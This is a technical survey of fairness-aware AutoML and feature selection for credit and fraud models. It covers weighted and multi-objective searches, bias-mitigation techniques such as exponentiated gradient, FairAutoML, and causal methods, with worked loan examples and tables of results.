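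FB-auto spares the user the difficult choice of a weight, but the weight then depends on which candidates are in the search space. Adding weak models that left average fairness unchanged would lower ρ̄, raise w and shift the final choice towards performance, even though nothing about the applicants had changed. The formula balances two averages, and no legal or ethical principle makes that balance the right one.

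### The bank-fraud study

Cruz and colleagues tested these methods on more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, collected over six months. The data came from Feedzai, the fraud-prevention company where four of the five authors worked. About one application in a hundred was fraudulent. The goal was to maximize recall, the share of fraud caught, while wrongly denying accounts to fewer than 5% of legitimate applicants.

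The fairness metric was the lowest false positive rate among the age groups divided by the highest, expressed as a percentage. It equals 100 if all age groups face the same risk of a wrongful refusal. The search space contained five types of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, and three ways of removing some of the legitimate applications from the training data. Each method had the same training budget, and the researchers averaged its results over 15 runs. TPE, in the table, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that models which settings good candidates tend to have.

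| Search | Ranks candidates by | Recall (test) | Fairness (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Recall | 68.1 | 45.0 |
| TPE | Recall | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| Hyperband | Recall | 68.4 | 35.2 |
| Fair random search | Both, w = 0.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| FairTPE | Both, w = 0.5 | 59.2 | 80.0 |
| Fairband | Both, w = 0.5 | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| FB-auto | Both, self-adjusting w | 64.0 | 74.2 |

The three searches that optimized only recall selected much less fair models. At these fairness levels, legitimate applicants in the worst-treated age group were refused at roughly two to three times the rate of those in the best-treated group. TPE and Hyperband gained only 0.4 points of recall at most over random search, and their models were about ten points less fair.

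FB-auto reduced the ratio between the worst-treated and best-treated groups to about 1.35. Its models approved an average of 411 more legitimate older applicants a month than the models Hyperband chose, but they also let through 44 more of every 1,000 fraudulent applications. Cruz and colleagues describe the same result in relative terms, as a 111% gain in fairness for a 6% loss of performance, though whether that loss is small depends on how much each fraud costs the bank.

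Equal weights did much more harm in Fairband, which lost almost 16 points of recall compared with Hyperband. Its models also did worse than FB-auto's on Fairband's own objective, which weights recall and fairness equally, averaging 67.0 on the test data against 69.1. A likely reason is that all candidates catch little fraud in the early rounds, so fairness dominates the ranking and Fairband eliminates candidates whose recall would have improved with more data.

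All seven methods scored higher for fairness on the test data than on the validation data, with FB-auto rising from 68.1 to 74.2. The results were less reassuring on three public datasets, all at least ten times smaller. On Donors Choose, which concerns school projects at risk of missing their funding targets, FB-auto's fairness dropped from 98.2 in validation to 86.5 in testing, still far above ordinary Hyperband's 35.0.

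### Searches that return the whole front

A search can also leave the weighting to the user and return the whole Pareto front. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, first tried existing multi-objective versions of Bayesian optimisation on the Adult and COMPAS data. When they tuned XGBoost, the fronts were about as good as those from random search, which needs far less computation to choose each candidate. They therefore built their own method, also on Hyperband. It scores each candidate under 100 random sets of weights and ranks it by its best score, so a candidate can survive by doing well under just one set. The software returns the Pareto front of all the candidates it has evaluated. With two, three or four objectives, the method found better fronts than the Bayesian methods in much less time.

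"Better" here means a larger hypervolume, the usual measure for comparing fronts. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that, with two objectives, hypervolume is the area a front covers relative to a fixed reference point. A front covers more area if it lies closer to the ideal or offers a wider range of trade-offs. Schmucker and colleagues put the reference point at the worst possible values, an error of 1 and a disparity of 1. With that reference point, the five loan models cover an area of 0.845. Removing M3 would reduce it by 0.0004, while removing M5 would reduce it by 0.023, over 50 times as much. A search can therefore raise its hypervolume far more by finding the model that rejects everyone than by finding one a lender would want to use.

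A weighted sum can also miss models on the Pareto front, such as M2. M2 beats M1 only if w is below 0.8974 and beats M3 only if w is above 0.8986, so no weight selects it. On a plot of disparity against error, M2 lies just above the straight line from M1 to M3, where the front curves slightly inward. A weighted sum finds only the points where the front bulges towards zero error and zero disparity. Cruz and colleagues accepted this limitation because the fronts in their experiments were mostly convex, meaning that they bulged in that direction. In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) found a front on Adult that curved the other way, where varying the weights would miss acceptable compromises.

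Their solution was to replace the weights with non-dominated sorting. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The software gives first rank to all candidates that no other candidate dominates, sets them aside, gives second rank to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on. Candidates with better ranks get more training. However, many candidates may share a rank, especially when there are many objectives, which Cruz and colleagues had raised as an objection to such methods. All five loan models, for example, would share first rank. The search then needs a second rule to choose among them, such as preferring candidates that differ most from the rest.

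*FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let users set their own priorities. It tunes random forests with an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 50 random candidates. In each of 25 generations, the software selects the best candidates by non-dominated sorting, recombines their settings and changes some at random. One setting is the percentage of training records in which the software flips the protected attribute, for example from male to female. A full run takes about ten minutes on a server with 32 processors.

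FairRF achieved a lower demographic-parity disparity than standard classifiers in seven of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. FairRF's scores in this comparison are averages over all the models on its Pareto front, so they do not describe any single model a user would choose. Against specialised methods, the results depended on the metric. Logistic regression trained on reweighted records gave the best trade-offs for demographic parity. A method that alters a random forest's predictions after training was best for the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. No method was clearly best for equal opportunity.

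### Is the rest of the front worth exploring?

If a law or regulator has already set a fairness limit, most of the Pareto front may be of no use. Perrone and colleagues use this argument to support threshold searches such as their own Fair Bayesian Optimization. A multi-objective search spends much of its computation on models that the lender is not allowed to use, and it needs more computation with each additional metric.

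They tested the argument by tuning random forests on the Adult dataset with their own threshold search and two multi-objective methods, giving each the same number of training runs. The multi-objective methods found a better front overall, with a larger hypervolume, but the threshold search did better among models with a disparity of at most 0.05 because it had concentrated on that region. A lender bound by that limit would not have benefited from the larger hypervolume.

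The 2020 experiments by Schmucker and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their paper shares five authors with Fair Bayesian Optimization, which has six. From each front, the team took the most accurate model with a disparity of at most 0.1 and compared it with the result of a constrained search under the same limit. The figures are validation errors.

| Model and dataset | Constrained search | Best acceptable model on the front |
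|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Adult | 0.160 ± 0.003 | 0.159 ± 0.001 |
| XGBoost, COMPAS | 0.313 ± 0.002 | 0.310 ± 0.001 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.167 ± 0.017 | 0.168 ± 0.002 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.316 ± 0.004 | 0.324 ± 0.003 |

Only the neural network on COMPAS shows a noticeable advantage for the constrained search. If the limit later changed from 0.1 to 0.05, the user could pick another model from the front without training anything new. The two experiments are compatible because the multi-objective method in the second one saves time by abandoning weak candidates early, and because a stricter limit wastes more of a multi-objective search. A limit of 0.05 leaves less of the front usable than a limit of 0.1.

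On large datasets, that waste includes a good deal of electricity. In *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization*, Candelieri and colleagues (2024) consider multi-objective search more versatile than optimising accuracy under a fairness threshold, but warn that its carbon footprint could be "dramatic".

Weerts and colleagues question the premise that the limit is known. The usual example, the four-fifths rule, applies to a narrow area of United States labour law, and turning it into a metric requires several simplifications. European anti-discrimination law depends on context and interpretation, so a fixed number is hard to justify in advance. In practice, people revise their metrics and limits as they learn about the problem and consult those affected. Knowing the whole front helps them do this, whereas a threshold search may have to restart after each revision.

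They also object that a threshold reduces the task to finding the most accurate model it permits. Suppose the lender sets the disparity threshold at τ = 0.12. The search returns M2, with an error of 0.158 and a disparity of 0.11. M3 would cut the disparity by more than half while raising the error by 0.7 percentage points, but a lender who sees only M2 has no reason to ask for it. Cruz and colleagues make a similar complaint about constrained searches and add that the single trade-off such a search targets may not be achievable.

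Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold makes it much simpler to choose a model and explain the choice. With a front, somebody still has to choose, and a lender may choose M1. Showing the trade-offs therefore protects applicants only if whoever makes the choice is accountable for it. The front may also leave out important considerations. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (2024) warns that methods which oversimplify fairness can do more harm than good, and this criticism applies as much to a front drawn for one fairness metric as to a threshold on that metric.

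A front found by search also shows only the best of the candidates tried. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) derives the best achievable front over all possible yes-or-no decision rules, including rules that use group membership. For a lender, the rules on this front set a separate cut-off on repayment probability for each group. The front depends on the population, on what the lender and the applicants gain or lose from each outcome, and on the fairness metric, but not on the algorithm. To calculate it, the lender needs only a good estimate of how repayment probabilities are distributed within each group, and can then see how far its own models fall short. That gap bears on whether the lender could have met its goals with less inequality, a question that arises in discrimination cases.

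Their result is also a reason to inspect the front before choosing from it. Under some fairness metrics, the front includes rules that approve applicants below a cut-off and reject those above it, so the loans go to people less likely to repay. Few lenders or applicants would defend such a rule, even though it is optimal for the two chosen objectives.

The two approaches can be combined. Weerts and colleagues suggest using constraints to rule out the clearly unacceptable part of the front and using the search budget on the rest. For example, if the lender capped disparity at 0.12 and error at 0.20, the search would drop M1 and M5 and present M2, M3 and M4 with their figures. The caps can be looser than a final limit because they only need to exclude models that nobody would defend. Weerts and colleagues knew of no study that had compared this combination with either approach on its own.

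## Bias-mitigation steps as choices the search may make

Thresholds and weights only help a search choose among the models in its search space, and sometimes none of those models is both accurate and fair. *FairAutoML* (Wu and Wang, 2021) gives an example using Bank, a dataset from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, used to predict which clients will take out a term deposit. Wu and Wang ran FLAML, an open-source AutoML library, for four hours. When XGBoost was the only algorithm allowed, no candidate had a demographic-parity disparity of 0.01 or less. When the search could choose among seven algorithms, the few candidates that met this limit predicted very badly.

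The researchers then spent another four hours training each candidate twice, once normally and once with a bias-reduction technique. This easily produced fair models with reasonable accuracy, but training with the technique can take 10 to 100 times as long. A search that can switch such techniques on or off, or adjust their strength, therefore also has to determine when they are worth the extra training time.

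### Changing the data, the training or the predictions

Pre-processing techniques change the training data. Reweighing, for example, gives extra weight to combinations of group and outcome that are under-represented in the records. In-processing techniques build a fairness requirement into training. Post-processing techniques change the model's predictions without changing the model. For example, reject option classification resolves cases close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group.

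Cruz and colleagues point out a weakness in each approach. Pre-processing cannot guarantee a fair model, because training comes afterwards. In-processing often works only with particular algorithms and metrics. Post-processing requires data on people's groups when the model is in use, so a company might have to ask every client about ethnicity or religion. Weerts and colleagues found little guidance on which technique suits which situation, which is a good reason to include them in a search.

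Applying a bias-mitigation technique without testing it is risky. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, tested six established techniques on 16 models and four fairness metrics. On average, the techniques made both accuracy and fairness worse in 11% of cases. In another 28%, they improved fairness but did worse than a crude baseline, which overwrites a random share of the model's predictions.

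### How the exponentiated-gradient reduction works

Wu and Wang used the exponentiated-gradient reduction, an in-processing technique from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It works with any learning algorithm that can give some training records more weight than others. The technique turns the fairness limit into a cost for each individual decision, and the algorithm then minimises the total:

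Σᵢ [h(Xᵢ) · Cᵢ¹ + (1 − h(Xᵢ)) · Cᵢ⁰]

Here h(Xᵢ) is 1 if the model approves applicant i and 0 if it rejects them. Cᵢ¹ is the cost of approving that applicant, and Cᵢ⁰ is the cost of rejecting them. With no fairness constraint, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the total cost is the number of errors.

Suppose a lender approves group A more often than group B, and the groups are the same size. A penalty u on the gap in approval rates adds 2u to the cost of approving anyone in group A and subtracts 2u for anyone in group B. At u = 0.1, the costs are:

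| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Equivalent training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 0.2 | 1 | "Approve", weight 0.8 |
| Group A, defaults | 1.2 | 0 | "Reject", weight 1.2 |
| Group B, repays | −0.2 | 1 | "Approve", weight 1.2 |
| Group B, defaults | 0.8 | 0 | "Reject", weight 0.8 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so an ordinary algorithm can train on the same records with the weights in the last column. Wrongly rejecting someone in group B now counts for more than wrongly rejecting someone in group A. If u rises above 0.5, some labels flip, and the algorithm learns to approve people in group B who defaulted.

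Because the right penalty isn't known in advance, the technique trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty if the gap is too large or lowers it if the gap is below the limit, and trains again. The rule for these adjustments, called exponentiated gradient, multiplies the penalties by a factor that depends on the size of the violation. Every round is a full training run, which is why training takes so long. A search could tune both the maximum number of rounds and the allowed violation, which default to 50 and 0.01 in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit.

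### Randomised decisions

The technique returns several of its trained models, each with a probability, and draws one at random for every decision. Mixing models can satisfy a disparity limit with a lower error than any single model. Among the five loan models, the best single choice at τ = 0.08 is M3, with an error of 0.165. If the lender uses M1 for a random 24% of applicants and M3 for the rest, the average disparity is just under 0.08 (assuming both models favour the same group) and the average error falls to 0.161.

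Some applicants would get a loan from one model but not the other, so their outcome depends on which model is drawn, and a second application might get a different answer. Fixing the draw for each applicant would make the answer repeatable but no less arbitrary. Disparity metrics do not measure this arbitrariness, so a search that scores only error and disparity will not avoid it. The software must also store all the intermediate models, which is less feasible for large neural networks, as *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, points out.

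A grid-search version of the technique avoids the random choice between models by trying a fixed list of penalties and keeping the single model with the best trade-off. This is manageable if there are only a few constraints. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard descriptions of mitigation methods, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the allowed violation that the user enters. A lender that wants a disparity of at most 0.05 should therefore enter 0.025.

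Wu and Wang also found that the grid-search version performed well, but the randomised version was the best overall and became their default. A lender that needs repeatable decisions should exclude the randomised version before the search starts.

### FairAutoML: deciding when to mitigate

Wu and Wang's system, FairAutoML, extends FLAML with one extra choice, m:

minimise Err(h) over λ ∈ Λ and m ∈ {0, 1}, subject to disparity(h) ≤ τ

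The system trains each candidate with mitigation if m = 1 and without it if m = 0. Wu and Wang treated m as one more hyperparameter and found that most of the computing time went to mitigation runs that did not improve on the best acceptable model. Mitigating every candidate wasted time in the same way.

FairAutoML instead trains new candidates without mitigation and goes back to promising ones. At each step it takes the most accurate unmitigated candidate that misses the fairness limit, and retrains it with mitigation only if two conditions hold. The first is that mitigation looks like a faster route to a better acceptable model than ordinary tuning. For each of these two activities, the system estimates the time to the next improvement:

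estimated time = max(R − R₁, R₁ − R₂, 2(L₁ − L*) / s)

R is the time spent on the activity so far. R₁ is the time that had been spent on it when its best acceptable model was found, and R₂ the time when its second best was found. L₁ is the error of its best acceptable model, L* is the lowest error either activity has achieved within the limit, and s is the speed at which the activity has been reducing error. The estimate is the longest of the time since the last success, the time between the last two successes, and the time needed to catch up with the other activity. Failed mitigation runs correct a poor estimate, because each one increases R − R₁ until ordinary tuning looks faster.

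The second condition is that the candidate's predicted error after mitigation is below L*. This prediction is the candidate's current error plus the average increase from earlier mitigation runs. Suppose τ = 0.05, the best acceptable model is M3 with an error of 0.165, and mitigation has added 0.012 on average. M1 is worth mitigating, with a predicted error of 0.162, but M2 is not, at 0.170. The system uses a more optimistic prediction unless it is likely to find a better starting model soon and have time to mitigate it.

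Wu and Wang tested FairAutoML on Adult, Bank, COMPAS and MEPS, a survey of medical spending in the United States. They used demographic parity and equalised odds with limits of 0.05 and 0.01, and gave each search up to an hour on one processor core. FairAutoML found more accurate acceptable models than plain FLAML in almost every setting, except on COMPAS with several algorithms to choose from, where plain FLAML did just as well. FairAutoML's advantage was largest at the stricter limit. On MEPS with XGBoost, plain FLAML came close to FairAutoML at 0.05 but sometimes found no acceptable model at 0.01.

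FairBO, which also tunes only ordinary hyperparameters, did worse than plain FLAML, partly because it ignores how long each candidate takes to train. This omission matters more when searches have a time limit than when they have a fixed number of runs.

The researchers also compared the different ways of using mitigation. These are the errors of the best acceptable models from one run of each method per dataset:

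| Dataset | FairAutoML | Mitigate every candidate | Mitigation as a hyperparameter | No mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.213 |
| Bank | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| COMPAS | 0.328 | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.344 |
| MEPS | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.134 | 0.131 |

The differences are small, and single runs cannot establish them firmly. The saving in computing time is clearer, and FairAutoML did markedly better than both other uses of mitigation when searches lasted only five minutes. A simpler plan, which spends half the time tuning models and half mitigating bias in the most accurate ones, needed a lot of time to work well. One problem with that plan is that the most accurate model before mitigation is often not the most accurate afterwards.

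Wu and Wang acknowledge that FairAutoML offers little benefit if mitigation takes little time, because there is then little time to save. The user also has to choose a single mitigation technique for each search. Wu and Wang left automatically selecting and combining several techniques for future work.

### Fair-AutoML: repairing an existing model

Nguyen and colleagues' Fair-AutoML has almost the same name but a different purpose. It takes a user's model that treats groups unequally and retunes it with Auto-Sklearn, keeping the same type of classifier. It uses none of the mitigation techniques described above and relies instead on the weighted objective from the previous section.

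The system sets w, the weight on accuracy, itself. It starts from the value at which the supplied model scores the same as a constant model that gives everyone the more common answer:

w = f / (a − a₀ + f)

Here a is the accuracy of the supplied model, f is its disparity, and a₀ is the accuracy of the constant model. For M1, with M5 as the constant model, w = 0.18 / (0.85 − 0.76 + 0.18) = 0.67, and both models score 0.16. Each time the search finds a model that beats the constant one, it lowers w by 0.05 to emphasize fairness more. After too many failures in a row, it restores the previous w and keeps it. With only the five loan models, w would settle at about 0.32 and the search would return M4. The comparison with M5 keeps w from falling so low that rejecting everyone scores best.

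Fair-AutoML also saves time by narrowing the search space, using the best settings from earlier searches on similar datasets. The researchers prepared these settings from 231 datasets that record age, sex or race. To find the most similar dataset, the system adds the difference in the number of records to the difference in the number of features. Datasets usually have far more records than features, so the match depends mostly on the number of records, which has little to do with fairness.

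The test covered the same 16 models and four metrics, making 64 cases. Nguyen and colleagues counted a model as repaired if it became fairer and did better than the baseline of overwritten predictions. Fair-AutoML repaired 60 of the 64, compared with 28 for ordinary Auto-Sklearn and 44 for the best of the six established techniques. It also gave the best result of all the methods in 19 cases, while no other method did so in more than 10. However, a repair could make a model much less accurate. One random forest, trained to predict who survived the Titanic, lost 13 percentage points of accuracy while its demographic-parity disparity fell by 57 points.

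Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining their system with pre-processing techniques. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, published in April 2026, includes both pre-processing and in-processing techniques in the pipeline that the search optimises. Similarly, FairRF tunes how often it flips the protected attribute, and FairAgent uses a language model to help make such choices.

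### When the search leaves a technique unused

A search may never select a technique that is available to it. In their bank-fraud study, Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient to the search space, applying it to decision trees with the aim of equalizing false positive rates across age groups. In 15 runs of FB-auto, their search with a self-adjusting weight, every selected model was an ordinary LightGBM (boosted-tree) model. Only one model trained with exponentiated gradient reached the Pareto front.

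This decision looks reasonable given the evidence available to the search. FB-auto's score included the fairness metric that the technique was meant to improve, so the search was not optimizing for accuracy alone. Training time did not count against the technique either, because the budget measured the share of the training data each candidate used, regardless of how many rounds of training it needed. The LightGBM models offered better combinations of fraud detection and fairness.

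But the experiment does not show whether mitigation was worthwhile, because it compared single decision trees with mitigation to boosted trees without it, and single trees are usually less accurate. A controlled test would train LightGBM with and without exponentiated gradient. FairAutoML routinely produces such pairs because it retrains a candidate with the same settings, so anyone reviewing the search can see what mitigation changed.

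A search can also discard a useful mitigation step because its score leaves out the step's main benefit. Suppose a step adds 0.004 to a lender's error but reduces the disparity between men and women by 0.01 and the disparity between age groups by 0.10. At w = 0.8, a score that includes only error and the gender disparity gets worse by 0.0012, so the search switches the step off. If the score also includes the age disparity, it improves by 0.0188 and the search keeps the step.

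The score has to include the disparity for every group that the mitigation step is meant to protect, on the metric it is meant to improve. The validation data also needs enough people from each group to show the difference. Some benefits will not appear in the score, such as protection for kinds of applicants who are missing from the data. If a lender wants a step for such a reason, it should make that step compulsory.

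### Removing steps before the search

Designers can also remove harmful steps before the search begins. Neutatz and colleagues recommend removing the option to fill gaps with the column's average when fairness matters, because this step can introduce bias. Suppose 900 applicants in group A have recorded incomes averaging £52,000, and 100 in group B have recorded incomes averaging £32,000. The overall average is £50,000, so each missing income in group B is filled with a figure £18,000 above that group's average. If incomes are missing more often in group B, most of the errors fall on that group. Banning the average may not be enough, because the overall median could cause a similar problem when most recorded incomes belong to group A.

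Banning a step takes no computing time, and the step stays excluded even if it would score well on validation data by chance. But the ban also applies to datasets where the step would do no harm. Neutatz and colleagues warn that removing too much from the search space can leave no accurate pipelines, while removing too little makes the search inefficient, so CAML adapts its search space to each task.

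A setting removed from the search may stay in the pipeline at its default value, as in CAML. Removing the switch for a mitigation technique then means that no candidate uses the technique if its default is "off", and every candidate must use it if its default is "on". Requiring mitigation in every candidate wasted most of the computing time in Wu and Wang's experiments.

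## Automated feature selection under fairness and privacy limits

A lender can remove columns from its data before the search as easily as it can remove processing steps, and the obvious column to remove is the sensitive attribute. A hypothetical example shows how much disparity can remain after that column is removed.

Suppose the lender has records on 500 people in group A, of whom 70% repaid, and 500 in group B, of whom 40% repaid. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 20% in the south. In group B, 20% live in the north and 80% in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners repay at the same rate, so postcode adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the group. The model approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%.

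| Columns available | Approved in A | Approved in B | Disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and postcode | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Postcode only | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.45 |

Without the group column, the model learns that 64% of northerners and 46% of southerners repaid, so it approves northerners and refuses southerners. Postcode predicts repayment only because it correctly identifies the group for 80% of applicants. Deleting postcode too closes the approval gap between the groups, but leaves the model no way to distinguish applicants.

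Real data contains many such proxies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* that almost every column in a large dataset has some statistical link to the sensitive attribute, so deleting every linked column would ruin accuracy. The lender therefore has to decide which ones matter enough to remove.

Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, propose a way to detect sensitive attributes without training a model. They measure how strongly each column depends on the outcome, and treat an attribute such as race or gender as sensitive if its dependence is at or above the median for all columns. Several attributes that researchers usually treat as sensitive did not lead to unequal results in their four datasets. The median is an unreliable threshold,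 though, because adding a few irrelevant columns lowers it, which can make an attribute count as sensitive even though its dependence on the outcome has not changed.

Another way is to measure a column's effect on fairness directly, by leaving it out or by shuffling its values between people, as in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026). Shuffling the postcodes in the example would bring both groups' approval rates to about 50%, so postcode accounts for the whole disparity of 0.60. But if a second column carried the same information, retraining the model without one of them would leave the disparity unchanged, so each column would appear to have no effect on fairness.

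### Declarative Feature Selection

A search can avoid that mistake by judging whole subsets of columns by the models they produce. In Declarative Feature Selection, which Neutatz and colleagues tested in 2021, the user names a dataset, a type of model and a list of limits, such as accuracy above 80% and an equal-opportunity score above 90%. A search strategy proposes a subset, and the software trains and tunes a model on it and checks the limits on validation data. If the model misses any of them, the software calculates how far away it is:

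distance = Σ (δₘ − cₘ)², summed over the limits that the model misses

Here δₘ is the score the model achieved and cₘ is the score the user requires. Squaring penalises one large miss more than several small ones. Under the limits above, a subset with accuracy 0.78 and fairness 0.78 has a distance of 0.0148. One with accuracy 0.72 and fairness 0.82 has a distance of 0.0128, so the search ranks it higher. CAML, which adds up the shortfalls without squaring them, would rank the first higher. A subset that meets every limit on validation data must also meet them on test data before the software returns it.

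Neutatz and colleagues compared 16 strategies on 19 datasets. They generated 3,318 scenarios by randomly drawing a dataset, one of three model types and a set of limits. Every scenario had a time limit between ten seconds and three hours. Each also required a minimum F1 score, an accuracy measure that suits data with few positive cases. Some scenarios also limited the number of features, the equal-opportunity disparity, the privacy budget, or the damage that deliberately altered inputs could do.

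Forward selection starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, while backward selection starts with all of them and removes one at a time. Ranking strategies sort the columns by a score and search only for how many to keep. Other strategies switch individual columns on and off. With tuned models, the results were:

| Strategy | Satisfiable scenarios met |
|---|---|
| All columns, no selection | 21% |
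| Backward selection | 28% |
| Multi-objective evolutionary search | 49% |
| Forward selection that can undo earlier choices | 59% |
| Best ranking strategy | 60% |
| Learned chooser | 70% |

A scenario is "satisfiable" if at least one strategy succeeded on it. Backward selection did badly because most limits favour small subsets, which it reaches last and often too late. The learned chooser picks a strategy for each new scenario, using one random forest per strategy to predict whether that strategy will succeed. The inputs are the dataset size, the model type, the limits, and how far the full set of columns is from meeting those limits on a sample of 100 records.

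The chooser beats the best single strategy by ten points, which helps a user who can run only one strategy. A user with spare processors would gain more from running several strategies in parallel than from the chooser. The best ranking strategy and the revisable forward selection together succeeded in 83% of the scenarios, and a set of five strategies succeeded in 94%.

Neutatz and colleagues also checked whether feature subsets chosen for logistic regression still worked with other models. The equal-opportunity limit held in 95% of cases with decision trees, but only 79% with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. A team that changes its model therefore needs to measure disparity again, even if it keeps the same features.

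### Why accuracy rankings fail at strict fairness limits

Suppose a ranking by predictive value puts income first, then postcode, savings and years in the job. A ranking strategy can keep only the top one, two, three or four columns, which gives four of the 15 possible non-empty subsets. It cannot keep income and savings while leaving out postcode, although the lender may need that subset.

Any small subset of features can satisfy a limit on their number, but a strict fairness limit may require the search to remove one strong predictor and keep weaker ones. On the Adult census data, ranking features by variance, the simplest ranking, was the fastest strategy when the limit allowed a disparity above 0.19. At stricter limits, the fastest strategies were mostly those that switch individual columns on or off.

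A breakdown by type of limit shows the same pattern. Revisable forward selection satisfied equal-opportunity limits in 71% of scenarios, compared with 43% for the best overall ranking strategy. However, every figure in that comparison is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests it covers only about seven scenarios.

Selecting features for accuracy can increase or reduce disparity. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports changes in disparity from −0.44 to +0.29 on the Adult dataset for a standard selector that keeps a fixed percentage of the columns. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested the effect of adding features when a language model predicts from tabular data and case-note summaries. Giving the model up to ten features beyond the most important one did not reliably improve fairness and sometimes widened the gaps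 between groups.

A ranking can also include fairness from the start. *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scores columns by how well they preserve the similarities between people in the full data, minus a penalty for association with protected attributes. The method does not use outcomes, which is an advantage when the recorded outcomes are biased, as arrest records may be. However, without outcomes it cannot measure whether the columns it keeps are useful for the prediction. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) lets the user set an "unfairness weight" that trades fairness against accuracy when selecting features.

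### Causal feature selection

Some links between a column and the sensitive attribute may be acceptable. Women and men might choose loans of different lengths, for example, and a lender may consider it fair to treat long and short loans differently. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, let the user mark such columns as admissible. If A stands for the admissible columns, a model is causally fair when

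P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s), do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = s′), do(A = a))

for every value of each variable. The notation do(S = s) means setting S to s by intervention, as in an experiment. If someone could change an applicant's group while holding the length of the loan fixed, the chance of approval should stay the same.

Because nobody can run that experiment, the SeqSel algorithm relies on statistical tests of the existing records. It first keeps every column that is unrelated to the sensitive attribute among people with the same values on some set of admissible columns. It then also keeps any remaining column that doesn't help predict the outcome, given the admissible columns and those already kept. In the postcode example, with no admissible columns, postcode fails both tests because it reveals the group and predicts repayment.

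On the medical-spending and German Credit data, SeqSel reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy. It did less well on COMPAS, where the admissible columns, such as prior convictions, were correlated with race. The causal definition of fairness permits disparity that arises through admissible columns, so a model that meets it can still fail demographic parity.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data and the model. One is faithfulness, which means that causal connections always show up as statistical ones. Suppose two yes-or-no columns agree for everyone in group A and disagree for everyone in group B, and each is "yes" for half of each group. Neither column alone reveals a person's group, so SeqSel keeps both, but together they identify it. Faithfulness assumes that such cases do not occur.

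SeqSel's second step also assumes an ideal classifier that ignores columns that add nothing to its predictions. Galhotra and colleagues found that their actual classifier gave weight to several of the columns restored in that step. Those columns carry information about the sensitive attribute, so the proof does not cover a classifier that uses them.

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that there is no clear rule for choosing admissible columns, and that a different choice can reclassify an unfair column as fair. Their algorithm, FairCFS, does not require admissible columns. It finds the Markov blankets of the outcome and the sensitive attribute. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting it. FairCFS then keeps the columns in the outcome's blanket that are independent of the sensitive attribute once some or all of the attribute's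 own blanket is known.

That condition can be too weak. Suppose gender affects occupation, occupation affects income, and income affects repayment. Income is independent of gender among people with the same occupation, so FairCFS can keep income, but it drops occupation because occupation is directly linked to gender. Incomes are still lower for one gender overall, so a model that uses income without occupation can approve fewer people of that gender. SeqSel would keep income on these grounds only if the user had declared occupation admissible, which would at least make that judgement explicit.

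Ling and colleagues report fairer results than eight other methods on seven datasets, but some of the models were inaccurate. With logistic regression on COMPAS, accuracy was 0.57, compared with about 0.68 for six causal methods that ignore fairness. On German Credit it was 0.698, slightly below the 0.70 that approving everyone would achieve, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. At that accuracy, low disparity may only mean that the model predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone.

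Small samples weaken both methods. In a simulation by Galhotra and colleagues with 1,000 records, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 5 harmless columns out of 500, and about 47 out of 1,000. A second version, GrpSel, tests columns in batches and splits a batch only if the batch fails the test. GrpSel made no such errors with up to 900 columns and fewer than five with 1,000 columns. On German Credit, GrpSel needed 81 tests, while SeqSel needed 525.

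Dropping a harmless column only reduces accuracy somewhat. Missing a real link is worse for applicants, because it keeps a proxy among the selected columns. A test is more likely to miss a link when it has to compare people who match on several columns. The smallest dataset in the FairCFS experiments has 395 students. Matching them on five yes-or-no columns creates 32 cells with an average of about 12 students each, too few to detect a moderate link.

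Zhang and colleagues adapt the causal approach to features that arrive one at a time, such as new fraud signals that a bank keeps developing. Their algorithm removes proxies, then re-evaluates columns it had set aside as redundant. For instance, if savings duplicated the information about repayment in postcode, it becomes useful once postcode is removed. Across five datasets, the method improved equalised odds by an average of 52% over six competing methods, with almost no change in average accuracy.

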